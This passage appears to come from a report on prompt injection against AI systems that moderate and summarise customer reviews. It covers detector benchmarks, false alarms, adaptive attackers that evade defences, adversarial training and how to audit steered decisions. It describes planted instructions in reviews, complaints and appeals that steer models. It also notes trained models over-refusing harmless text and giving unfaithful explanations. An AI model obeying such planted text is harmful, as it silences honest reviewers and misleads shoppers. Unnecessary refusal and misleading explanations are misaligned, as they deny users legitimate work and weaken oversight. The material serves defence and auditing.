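An injection detector scores each text, and the software blocks those above a threshold. Most detectors are small classifiers that a platform can place in front of its model without changing anything else.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen detectors on the kinds of text that AI agents receive from other software. One test used office, travel and bank records. Another used shop and airline records, with instructions planted in product names, which a marketplace seller could write. A third used emails, tables and answers about code. The first two figures for each detector show how much harmless text it flagged at its normal setting. The other three show how many attacks it caught when Liu set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless text.

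| Detector | Harmless office, travel and bank records flagged | Harmless shop and airline records flagged | Attacks caught, office, travel and bank | Attacks caught, shop | Attacks caught, emails, tables and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
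| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A detector's good score on one test was a poor guide to its score on the next. PIGuard did well on emails, tables and code because its developers had trained it on 1,116 examples from the same collection. Liu concludes that detectors work on text that resembles their training data in form, so a platform would have to test detectors on its own reviews. The tests used only published attacks. An attacker who knew the detector would get more through, so the catch rates are upper limits.

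When attacks are rare, even a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector with that rate screened the 70.1 million reviews that Trustpilot received in 2025, and 70,000 of them contained an instruction, the high estimate based on résumés. If it caught 82% of these, it would raise about 57,000 correct alarms and 700,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 13 would be right. Checking them all would take staff about 2,100 hours at ten seconds each, or 88,000 hours at the seven minutes that Trustpilot says a review used to take.

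### Honest reviews that look like attacks

Reviews often give people useful advice in the form of commands, such as "ignore the photos" or "do not book the ground floor". An injection detector may have learned to associate such wording with attacks. These warnings are probably more common in negative reviews, so false alarms could suppress criticism even without an attacker, although nobody appears to have measured this.

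Some genuine reviewers will also mention instructions to AI. A diner might joke that any robot reading the review should send a better waiter. A hotel guest might quote a card in the room that asked guests to have their AI assistants write five-star reviews. Removing the guest's review would protect the hotel that tried to cheat.

Detectors often flag harmless text that mentions subjects such as security or instructions. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. But it flagged 31% of 872 harmless messages chosen from public collections because they mentioned such subjects. A simple list of suspicious phrases flagged 23% of a larger harmless set and caught only 3.5% of attacks in the main test.

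No threshold fixed the problem of false alarms. The detector was highly confident in most of its mistakes, so sending only doubtful cases to staff would not have cleared the harmless messages it flagged. Extra training on harmless look-alikes nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples but left most of the false alarms on the public messages. Shire and Kim deliberately chose hard cases, and a detector would flag a much smaller share of ordinary restaurant reviews.

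Other filters wrongly flag harmless text less often. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested general safety filters on harmless prompts that contained words typical of injections. With three such words in each prompt, the filters flagged between 0% and 10.6% of the prompts.

Written rules may handle quotations and jokes better than a classifier. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that first locates the passages that most influenced a model's answer, then gives them to a second model with rules on what counts as an injection. The rules already exempt harmless instructions that the task requires, and a platform could add an exemption for quotations. The second model gives a reason, which staff can check. This approach also copes better with long texts. When a model summarised government reports, a plain injected instruction worked 86% of the time both with no defence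 and with Meta's detector. With the new monitor it worked 6% of the time, and summaries of clean reports got no worse.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. Rejecting the review silences an honest customer, and deleting only the flagged sentence would remove the main point of the hotel guest's review. A milder response is to publish the review, keep it out of the model's context, and have a person decide whether it belongs in the summary.

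### Judging each review alone

Detectors look for injected instructions, but a platform can also assume that some will get through and limit what they can change. To do this for product reviews, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend having a model mark each review separately against fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use". A planted instruction can then change only the marks for its own review, because the code that adds up the marks doesn't follow instructions written in reviews.

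That review can still falsely claim every merit on the list, but so can an ordinary fake review, and it still counts as one customer. In the earlier example of 200 reviews, a seller would therefore need 400 such reviews to cut the negative share to 10%, the same number as with ordinary fakes.

Isolating reviews from one another protects honest critics from instructions in other people's reviews. It does little against a fake review that contains an instruction to approve it, because the model has to read that review to judge it. Restricting the answer to "publish" or "reject" doesn't help either, because the attacker wants one of the two permitted answers.

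Fixed categories can also leave out important complaints when nobody is attacking. If a platform's list for hotels covers only location, staff and price, the summary will omit reports of food poisoning. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest asking a model to propose the categories. The model would have to base them on the type of product rather than the reviews, or a planted review could influence the list. The platform could also add a category for other serious problems and have staff read those reviews.

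Using a separate prompt for each review adds little cost. Suppose each of the 200 reviews has 100 tokens and the platform's rules take up 400. A single prompt containing the rules and all the reviews would have 20,400 tokens, while 200 separate prompts would have 100,000 in total, because each repeats the rules. At Jev's price of about four cents per million tokens, the separate prompts would cost less than half a cent altogether. A larger model would cost more, but the platform can store the marks, so it needs to process each review only once.

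Shopping agents that browse websites can use a similar design. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, used the structure of each page's code to find reviews, comments and advertisements and replace them with labelled blanks. When the agent needed information from a review, it asked a second model, which could answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list. None of the attacks they planted succeeded, and on ten test websites the agents completed about as many tasks as without the defence, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost.

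The guarantee covers only what the agent does, so the second model's answers can still be false. For example, a review can get the second model to answer "no" falsely when the agent asks whether it mentions illness. If one blank covers a whole list of reviews, a planted review could presumably distort the answer for all of them. The design also assumes that a website's owner is honest, so it offers no protection against a business like the spa in Costa Rica, which put the instructions on its own site.

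*Prismata* (2026) goes further and removes every kind of content the task doesn't need. An agent that cancels a subscription never sees reviews or marketplace listings. But an agent that helps a shopper find a clean hotel needs the reviews, so this defence leaves it exposed to instructions injected into them, which is the case that matters most here.

### Training the model

Developers also train models to rank instructions by source, with the platform's rules above the user's request and both above any instructions in the text the model is processing. They train the model on examples where these sources conflict and reward answers that follow the higher-ranked source. This helps only to a degree. Geng and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to resist prompt injection, still carried out the injected task in 76% of cases.

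Such training can also make a model refuse harmless text. In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a model trained with one of these methods, StruQ, refused 70% to 71% of a small set of harmless texts that contained words such as "ignore" or "override". One of these texts explained how to ignore spaces when comparing two files.

An attacker can change the wording after the training ends, so Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SafeReview*, trained two models against each other. An attacking model wrote 8 to 12 sentences to insert in a scientific paper and was rewarded for each point they added to the paper's score. The reviewing model then learned to give the altered paper the same review as the original. The two took turns over several rounds. The researchers trained them on 500 papers and tested them on 1,286 papers from a different conference, using the real decisions as the standard.

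| Reviewing model | Weak papers wrongly accepted | Good papers wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no attack | 30.1% | 45.9% |
| SafeReview, no attack | 29.5% | 36.7% |
| Original, attack | 48.3% | 25.9% |
| Trained in a single round, attack | 40.5% | 37.5% |
| SafeReview, attack | 38.2% | 33.7% |
| Original with Meta's detector, attack | 10.6% | 88.1% |

SafeReview undid about half of the damage on weak papers and made no more mistakes on untouched papers than the original did. Repeated rounds gained only 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points over a single round, depending on the attacking model. Against the largest attacker, SafeReview still accepted 45.3% of weak papers. The loop ends by training the reviewing model, so no attacker in it was trained against the final version.

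Meta's detector accepted few weak papers because it blocked nearly all papers, including most of the good ones. Each paper was split into sections, and an alarm on any section led to rejection. A detector that handles short reviews well could do as badly on a long complaint with attachments.

The same attacks worked better on commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly accepted 24.5% of weak papers without an attack and 86.2% with one, while GPT-5.4's rate rose from 32.7% to 51.6%. Customers can't retrain these models as Xin and colleagues retrained theirs, so a platform that uses one depends largely on the provider for this defence.

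### Attackers who adapt

Tests with a fixed list of attacks make defences look better than they are. Geng and colleagues had a language model rewrite each injected instruction in ten styles, such as an author's note or a system update. The same model then made the text subtler if the defence blocked it, or more insistent if the target model ignored it. The table gives averages over 13 sets of tasks, from answering questions to summarising reports.

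| Defence | How it works | Task score without an attack | Fixed attack succeeded | Adapted attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 56% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | Removes suspect text | 74% | 11% | 86% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 66% | 30% | 92% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 72% | 27% | 79% |
| DataSentinel | Detector | 55% | 26% | 45% |
| Attention Tracker | Detector | 15% | 0% | 1% |
| SecAlign++ | Training | 58% | 4% | 21% |

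The two defences that held up best against attacks were also among the most harmful to normal use. Attention Tracker stopped nearly every attack by blocking nearly everything. SecAlign++ lowered the score on clean tasks from 74% to 58%. The tests used a small model, and the attacker learned after every attempt how the defence had reacted. A review platform reveals less, typically only whether a review appeared.

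In a public challenge whose data Microsoft released, contestants attacked a complete email assistant protected by several defences, revising their messages as they went. According to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), 0.814% of submissions fully succeeded in the first phase and 0.337% in the second. These rates are low, but about 200 attempts at the second rate would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. Full success also required the assistant to find the message and send the right content to the right address, whereas steering a single verdict takes fewer steps.

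In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". Google collects new attacks, generates variants of them and retrains its defences on the results. It reports that fewer attacks now succeed but gives no rates.

### Evidence outside the text

Fake-review detection already uses facts that a reviewer can't change through the text of a review, such as the age of the account, the time of posting, purchase records, and devices or payments that link one reviewer to another. Zendel and colleagues suggest that account histories and networks of reviewers could give AI agents stronger evidence than the text of a page.

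Account data, such as whether a purchase was verified, resists injection only if the platform keeps it separate from the review. If the model receives the account data in the same context as the review, a fake review can include its own line claiming a verified purchase. The platform can avoid this by using ordinary software to combine the model's label with the account data after the model has answered.

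Purchase records also help against false complaints. If a restaurant claims that a critic never ate there, a booking under the critic's name can refute the claim, so no model has to evaluate the restaurant's argument.

Links between accounts can expose fake reviews that look convincing individually. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined public ratings of AI agents on several blockchains. The rating system stopped agents from rating themselves under the same identity, but people evaded this by using another identity. Accounts funded from the same source gave the same scores to one agent after another. But on two of the blockchains, removing the suspect ratings left 77.9% and 86.8% of the affected agents with no valid rating. Similar filtering could leave a small business that has only a few reviews with none.

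Software that looks for coordinated attacks could also hide the reviews that other guests most need to read, because honest critics can look suspicious. A customer who opens an account only to report a bad experience has no review history. If a hotel kitchen makes a dozen guests ill in one week, their reviews arrive together, mention the same thing and may come from the hotel's own Wi-Fi network.

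A platform can also check whether a writer is in a position to make a claim. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) studied sellers who make a false factual statement about a competitor. None of twelve published defences could tell such statements from ordinary marketing. The attack succeeded in 50.7% of decisions by 13 AI agents, and deleting the statement reduced this to 10.3%. In a separate check on two agents, the deletion changed only 0.9% and 2.6% of honest choices. Deleting such statements would suit listings and owners' replies, where a business has little need to describe its rivals, better than customers' reviews, where comparing hotels is part of reviewing.

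### Paying for several defences

Platforms are likely to combine these defences, and their mistakes add up. If three filters each wrongly flagged 1% of honest reviews, and flagged different ones, they would affect about 2.1 million of the 70.1 million reviews in the Trustpilot example. Cleaning characters and judging reviews separately are the better defences to adopt first, because they cost little and neither removes a review from the site.

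Training is a larger commitment. Xin and colleagues used eight data-centre graphics processors to train a 14-billion-parameter model, and a platform would have to repeat the training as attacks change. A platform that uses a small model to save money may also wrongly remove more reviews, since Koide and colleagues found their defence against deceptive web pages practical mainly with stronger models.

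Holding a suspect review for a week keeps a fake from working during the period when fakes are most valuable, but it also hides the latest complaint about a bad hotel for that week. A platform could hold suspect praise until someone has checked it and publish suspect criticism while the check is pending. Rivals and extortionists who post fake one-star reviews would benefit, so the platform would need to check suspect criticism quickly as well.

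## Why steered decisions are hard to audit

None of these defences protects every decision, so platforms also need a way to find the decisions that attackers have already changed. Regulators need this too, as do customers whose reviews have disappeared.

To show that an attacker steered a decision, an auditor has to prove that the model would have decided differently without the attacker's text. The auditor can't infer this just from finding an injected instruction, since most injected instructions fail, or just from finding a wrong decision, since moderators also make mistakes when nobody is attacking.

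Even an auditor with full access can usually give only a probability that a particular decision was steered. Suppose the model removes a review in 90 of 100 reruns with a business's complaint in the context, and in 20 of 100 without it. At most 20 of the 90 removals would have happened anyway, so the chance that the complaint caused any particular removal is at least 70 in 90, or about 78%.

*CausalArmor* (2026), a defence for AI agents, expresses the same comparison as a difference between two logarithms:

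effect = log P(decision | full context) − log P(decision | context without the suspect text)

With natural logarithms, the effect in this example is about 1.5, and zero would mean the text made no difference. The measure suits agents because the user's request should determine what an agent does, so a strong effect from a web page is suspicious. But in moderation, the model is supposed to base its verdict on a stranger's text, so an auditor has to remove only the suspect sentence and keep the rest of the review.

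Removing one text at a time can also miss the cause. If a business puts the same instruction in both its complaint and its reply, the model may reach the same verdict when only one of them is removed, so the auditor would have to remove both at once. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which studies explanations of denied requests, describes the general problem that when several reasons are each enough to produce a decision, none of them is necessary.

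### What the records leave out

A steered removal looks like an ordinary mistake. If a platform wrongly removes 20 of every 1,000 reviews by accident and one more because of an attack, only one in 21 wrong removals comes from steering. Steering can be even harder to notice in recommendations and summaries. Claude Opus 4.6 demoted the earbuds brand in Paeng's experiment without refusing to answer, and AI summaries soften criticism even without an attacker.

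The text that could show whether an injected instruction steered a decision may no longer exist. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence in an AI system by how quickly it disappears. The full context comes second, after the contents of the processor's memory, because it is usually lost after the model answers unless the operator stores it.

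Some platforms may store the review but not the complaint, the owner's reply or the other reviews in the batch, any of which could contain the instruction. An auditor also needs both the original review, to check for invisible characters, and the cleaned version, to see what the model received.

A rerun months later may also test a different model from the one that made the decision, because a company that supplies a model to platforms can update or retire it without notice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for a verifiable, dated record that links each output to the exact model version, settings and retrieved text behind it. They say investigators who see a system only from outside have no such record.

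Their paper sorts investigators by what they can reach. Applied to reviews, the differences look roughly like this:

| Investigator | Evidence within reach | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Company that made the model | The model, its training data and its versions | Whether training or an update explains the behaviour |
| Platform that uses the model | Prompts, logs, complaints and account data, if it kept them | Whether the verdict changes without the suspect text |
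| Reviewer or regulator without the platform's help | Published reviews, notices and their timing | That a pattern of removals is unusual |

A reviewer whose post has disappeared may know only the general reason for the removal. Google's *Appealing a removed review in Germany* tells reviewers that a notice of removal for defamation doesn't necessarily mean the business has proved anything. Most such complaints merely claim that the reviewer was not a customer. An honest reviewer can answer that claim with a receipt, but can't tell from the notice whether the complaint also contained an instruction to a model.

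Investigators also have methods for tracing a model's output back to the passage that caused it. But as *PIShield* (2025) points out, these methods start from a case already flagged as suspect. They can help explain a known incident, but they don't help detect one that nobody has noticed.

### Stated reasons and real ones

An auditor might ask the model why it removed a review. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two ways the answer can mislead. An *incomplete* explanation leaves out something that influenced the decision, and an *unsound* one cites something that didn't. In the paper's example, a model chooses between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and favors the woman 74% to 26%. An explanation that mentioned only their personalities would be incomplete if age or sex had influenced the choice.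 Similarly, an explanation for removing a review might cite its abusive tone but omit the complaint that made the tone seem abusive.

Recent studies disagree on how much models' explanations reveal about their decisions. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* cites research in which the reasons models gave were mostly not enough to produce the models' answers. It also cites a test in which evaluators did little better than chance at noticing incomplete justifications of rule-based decisions.

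*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a second model predicted the first model's answers more accurately after seeing its explanations. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Explanations therefore contain information about how a model tends to decide. But even the best explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions, so an explanation is weak evidence about any one decision.

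Injected text makes explanations less reliable because an attacker can supply the explanation too. If the text contains a false complaint about a review, the model can repeat it as a respectable reason for removing that review. *AttriGuard* (2026), another defence for AI agents, rejects tests based on whether an action looks plausible because attackers can easily manipulate them. It instead tests what happens when the untrusted text loses its influence.

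### How many decisions to check

Without a suspect case, an auditor can draw decisions at random and examine each one. The number needed depends on the share of decisions that attackers have steered (p), the share of those that a checker would recognise (r), and the desired chance of finding at least one (C). Each check finds a steered decision with probability p × r, so n checks all fail with probability (1 − p × r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − C gives:

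n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p × r)

If one decision in 1,000 is steered and checkers recognise every case, an auditor needs to check 2,995 decisions for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If checkers recognise only 30% of cases, the number rises to 9,985. The table also covers audits of a group of decisions in which one in 50 is steered, for when the auditor can pick out such a group. The hours assume that each check takes seven minutes, the time Trustpilot's staff used to spend on a review.

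| Sample | Share steered | Share recognised | Checks needed | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 2,995 | 349 hours |
| Random | 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 9,985 | 1,165 hours |
| Targeted | 1 in 50 | 100% | 149 | 17 hours |
| Targeted | 1 in 50 | 30% | 498 | 58 hours |

Steered decisions are 20 times as common in a targeted sample as in a random one, so auditors need to review only about a twentieth as many decisions to find the same number. A platform could start with removals that followed a complaint, removals of verified-purchase reviews, and decisions where an injection detector flagged the complaint or reply.

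Finding one case doesn't show how common steering is. At a 30% recognition rate, an auditor would find about three cases on average in the 9,985 random checks, too few for a useful estimate. Estimating the rate to within about 20% would take roughly 100 recognised cases, or about 333,000 random checks. A targeted sample gives no information about decisions outside the target group, where a careful attacker would try to stay. An auditor would therefore need some random checks as well, even though most would find nothing.

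An audit that finds no steered decisions is also easy to misread, because checkers may miss some. If 2,995 checks find none and the checkers recognise every case, the platform can be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 decisions were steered. If they recognise only 30% of cases, it can be fairly confident only that the rate is below about one in 300.

### Storing, repeating and testing decisions

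Platforms could make most of this auditing easier by storing the exact context of each decision, along with the model version and settings. If a review and the rules came to 500 tokens, or about 2,000 characters, the contexts for the 70.1 million reviews that Trustpilot received in 2025 would take about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Storing the rules once, with a version number, would reduce this further. Privacy is a harder problem because complaints can contain names, bookings and medical details. A platform would need to limit access to the stored contexts and set a date for deleting them.

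If a platform stores the context of a decision, it can repeat that decision without the suspect text. It could do this for every complaint, and staff would need to examine only the cases where the verdict changed. Businesses and consumers flagged about 693,000 reviews on Trustpilot in 2024. At Jev's price of four cents per million tokens, judging each one again without the complaint would cost about $14. A larger model would cost more, but still little compared with staff time.

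Running the model with and without a complaint shows whether the decision depended on that complaint. A changed verdict doesn't prove an attack, because true complaints should change verdicts too, so somebody still has to check whether the complaint was true. If the complaint contains an instruction as well as evidence, the platform can delete only the instruction and run the model again.

Test reviews can show how well the checkers perform. A platform could write honest negative reviews, attach complaints that it knows contain injected instructions, and mix the results in with the cases its checkers receive. If they recognised 60 of 200 such cases, the estimated recognition rate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about six points either way. Across that range, the random sample would need between about 8,300 and 12,500 checks. The estimate would still be optimistic, because staff can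 write only the kinds of attack they know about.

Platforms can run such tests on a copy of their system, so that no customer sees an invented review. Outsiders who post test reviews on a live site would be publishing fake reviews, which breaks platforms' rules and could hurt a real business. They could instead recruit real customers to post honest reviews and record which reviews disappear. This would show how often honest reviews disappear, but it would not show the reason.

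### Comparing businesses

Steering could also show up as a business with far more removals than similar businesses. Such comparisons are already possible in Germany, though for removals after defamation complaints and not for injected instructions. According to Google's *Defamation Removal Notices in Germany*, Google Maps shows on a business's profile how many reviews Google removed in the past year after such complaints, given as a range, from a single review to "over 250". The Local's *How a Google Maps update exposes manipulated ratings in Germany* (2026) reported in May that some businesses had hundreds of reviews removed. ReviewRadar, an independent project, collects the notices about once a week in the country's 100 largest cities.

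The ranges in removal notices are too wide for precise comparisons. ReviewRadar estimates what a business's rating would be if every removed review had given one star. For a business with 200 reviews averaging 4.6 stars and a notice of "21 to 50" removals, the adjusted rating would be from 3.9 to 4.3.

A high count doesn't show that a business cheated either. German courts let a business challenge a review by claiming it has no record of the customer, and they generally order removal unless there is evidence to the contrary. The notices also leave out reviews that Google removed for breaking its own policies. A moderation model would probably make these policy decisions, so the count would not include reviews it was steered into removing.

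German courts have so far accepted notices about removed reviews. Pfitzer (2026), in *Hinweis auf entfernte Bewertungen*, describes a law firm that complained about three reviews, saying the reviewers had never been clients. The platform removed the reviews and put a notice on the firm's profile. In September 2026, the higher regional court in Munich rejected the firm's attempt to have the notice taken down. It held that the notice was true in substance and that users may compare providers by how many reviews have been removed. A court in Cologne had reached a similar result in June in a case about a doctor's practice. Both were urgent proceedings. Pfitzer, a lawyer, advises businesses to consider the notice before they complain, because one genuine bad review may do them less harm than the notice would. Publishing the number of removed reviews may therefore discourage some weak complaints.

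A platform has better data than the public and can compare removals with the number of negative reviews each business received. Suppose platforms usually remove 10% of a hotel's negative reviews, and one hotel has lost 12 out of 40 instead of the expected four. Chance alone would produce 12 or more removals at about one hotel in 2,600, so on a platform with 10,000 such hotels, about four would reach that number without any steering. Some hotels also receive more fake one-star reviews, which a platform ought to remove. The comparison is a good way to choose which decisions to rerun, but it can't establish that any of them was steered.

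### A proposal from grant evaluation

Public agencies that fund research face a similar problem if they use a language model to help score applications, because applicants want a high score and could hide instructions in their text. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a way to record each evaluation so that outsiders can verify the record without learning the scoring criteria.

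Software first computes a *hash* of the application, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It then removes hidden text and invisible characters, records everything suspicious in a *sanitisation report*, and computes a second hash of the cleaned version. The model runs inside a protected area of the processor that the computer's operator can't read or alter. The processor signs a statement of which model, criteria and prompt it loaded, a step called *remote attestation*. The system then signs a dated bundle of the hashes, that statement and the model's output, and stores it in a log that nobody can change unnoticed. An auditor can check the bundle against a public list of hashes of the approved versions. A human review panel makes the funding decision.

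This is a design, and Bicakci reports no trial of it or measurements of its cost. He also says it doesn't show whether an evaluation was fair or correct. A decision steered by visible text would pass every check, because the approved model processed the genuine application and nobody altered its answer afterwards.

Several parts of Bicakci's proposal would still be useful on a review platform: hashes of the original and cleaned text, a list of what the cleaning removed, and a dated record of the model and prompt versions. These would close the gaps in the logs described above without special hardware. Bicakci also warns that an agency has a conflict of interest if it keeps its own list of approved versions, and prefers an independent custodian. A platform whose decisions are in dispute has the same conflict.

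Other parts transfer less well. A grant application is one document by one applicant, whereas the context for a review may include a complaint, a reply and other customers' reviews. The platform would have to record all of them, or the bundle could leave out the attacker's text. A hash can confirm that a stored text is unchanged but can't restore a deleted one, so the platform must also keep the text. A panel makes the final decision on a grant, while software alone made about nine in ten of Trustpilot's removals.

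### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers review platforms and other companies that store and publish users' content, doesn't mention prompt injection. Article 17 requires these companies to provide a clear and specific statement of reasons whenever they remove a user's content or rank it lower for being illegal or against their rules. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, whether it followed a complaint, whether automated tools were involved, and how to appeal. Companies of every size must provide one if they have the user's contact details.

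A steered removal can comply with these requirements. A platform that doesn't know about an injected instruction will honestly state the wrong reason. Article 17 also doesn't require the platform to include the text of the complaint, which might expose the attack. Leaving a review out of an AI summary probably doesn't trigger the duty to give reasons, because the review stays visible and the platform hasn't found that it breaks any rule.

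The statements are public, but they aren't much help in finding steered decisions. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, which collects them from all kinds of online platforms, received about 3.8 billion in the six months before September 2026. 43% of the decisions were fully automated, and the most common ground was "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025), by the American think tank ITIF, recommends that the Commission replace vague grounds with specific ones. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the database does not contain the moderated content, so nobody can search it for injected text. Researchers may be able to request that content under a separate article of the DSA.

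Under Article 20, larger platforms must also let authors appeal free of charge for at least six months, and must give the same right to businesses whose complaints they rejected. Qualified staff must supervise the appeal decisions, which platforms may not make "solely on the basis of automated means". The author or business can then take the dispute to an independent body, which normally decides within 90 days, though its decision isn't binding. To have the evidence ready, a platform would therefore need to keep each context for at least nine months. Micro and small enterprises are exempt from these appeal rules unless they run a very large platform.

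The strictest rules cover platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated Google Maps and Amazon's store as such platforms in 2023. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess certain risks every year, including how "intentional manipulation of their service" affects those risks. Injected instructions fit that wording well. Article 37 also requires a yearly independent audit, with access to all relevant data, at the platform's expense. An auditor could use that access to rerun decisions, but the Act doesn't specifically require this, and an auditor can't recover contexts that the platform never stored.

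The EU also has an AI Act, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite because it requires automatic logs that let investigators reconstruct how a system worked. That requirement covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but review moderation doesn't appear to be listed as high-risk.

### Appeals as another way in

An appeal can contain an injected instruction just as a complaint can, so a business whose complaint failed can try again on appeal. The Digital Services Act requires human supervision, but this helps only if staff read the case themselves and not just a model's summary.

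Sending an honest reviewer's appeal back to the same model is unlikely to help, since the models Lu and colleagues tested did not return to their first verdicts when asked to reconsider. A fairer appeal would leave out the first verdict and the complainant's wording, and add only facts that someone has checked, such as a booking record.

### What American law covers

The main American text is the *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. The rule took effect in October 2024. It mostly regulates the businesses that might manipulate platforms, whereas the European act mostly regulates the platforms themselves.

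The rule bans businesses from writing, selling or buying reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience. It also bans review suppression, which it defines more narrowly than this report does. No one may try to prevent or remove a review through a groundless legal threat, a physical threat, intimidation or a knowingly or recklessly false public accusation. Businesses also may not hide reviews of their own products for being negative while claiming to show most of them. The full text is attached to the FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), a letter to suspected offenders that threatens penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

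The rule doesn't mention instructions to AI models, so how it applies to them depends on what else the attacker did. No court appears to have tested it on such a case, so the following readings are inferences from its wording.

| Attack | Does the 2024 rule cover it? |
|---|---|
| Fake review that contains an instruction | Yes, because the review is fake, with or without the instruction |
| Public reply that falsely accuses the reviewer and contains an instruction | Probably, if the owner knew the accusation was false and wanted the review removed; the instruction adds nothing |
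| Private complaint to the platform that contains an instruction | Probably not, unless it also makes a groundless legal threat |
| Instruction on the business's own website to ignore criticism | Probably not, because it is neither a review nor a threat |
| Summary that omits criticism after an attack | Probably not, because the reviews can still be displayed |

The attacks closest to pure prompt injection are thus the least likely to be covered. The FTC's older and more general power against unfair or deceptive practices could fill the gap. FTC staff apply similar logic to the order of reviews. Putting all five-star reviews first isn't suppression under the rule, but it could break the general ban if it makes negative reviews hard to find. The agency has also used that power against companies accused of hiding reviews. Calandrino's *Beyond Fake Reviews* cites the FTC's 2022 order against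 Fashion Nova, a clothing retailer, over allegations that it had blocked negative reviews.

The staff guidance says brokers and reputation management companies can be liable under the rule, but ordinary consumers can't be liable for what they write in reviews. The rule doesn't require a retailer that only hosts reviews to investigate whether they are fake. Private parties can't sue under the rule, so a hotel guest whose review has disappeared would have to rely on the FTC to act. Courts can impose penalties only for knowing violations, so penalties would be unlikely if a steered model hid negative reviews on a retailer's own site without the retailer's knowledge.

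### Secrecy and outside access

Platforms have good reason to keep their systems secret. Bicakci argues that applicants who know a model's exact criteria will write for the model instead of improving their projects. Each detail a platform reveals helps attackers in the same way. A statement of reasons that quoted the detector's score, for example, would give a broker the kind of feedback that helped the adapting attacker in Geng and colleagues' tests.

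Secrecy gives only limited protection, though. Bicakci accepts that applicants could still infer something about the criteria from the results. Brokers can do the same by watching which reviews appear, and they can practise on any model that is for sale. Platforms that operate in the EU must publish their moderation rules and describe the tools they use. They can reasonably keep secret only the exact prompt, the detector's threshold and the signals that link accounts.

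The argument for outside access is that the platform otherwise checks itself, and admitting that attackers had steered decisions would damage trust in every review on the site. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also observe that the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest to reach for whoever first noticed the harm. An honest reviewer can tell that a review is missing but can't see the AI moderator's context, which the platform has but may have no reason to check.

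Much of this dispute goes away if auditors, reviewers and the public each get different information. Auditors bound by confidentiality could see full contexts and rerun decisions, which would tell attackers almost nothing. Under the Digital Services Act, auditors of the largest platforms must already keep what they learn confidential, and the platforms may not use confidentiality to obstruct the audit. A reviewer could learn which sentence caused the problem and whether somebody had complained, without seeing a score. The public could see how many injected instructions a platform had found and how many decisions it had reversed as a result.

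If a platform tells a hotel guest that it objected to a quoted request for five-star reviews, the guest can explain the quotation, but the same message would show a broker which sentence to rewrite. The platform could reduce this risk by giving the fuller explanation only to accounts with a verified purchase or a long history, but honest first-time reviewers would then have the least information to use in an appeal.
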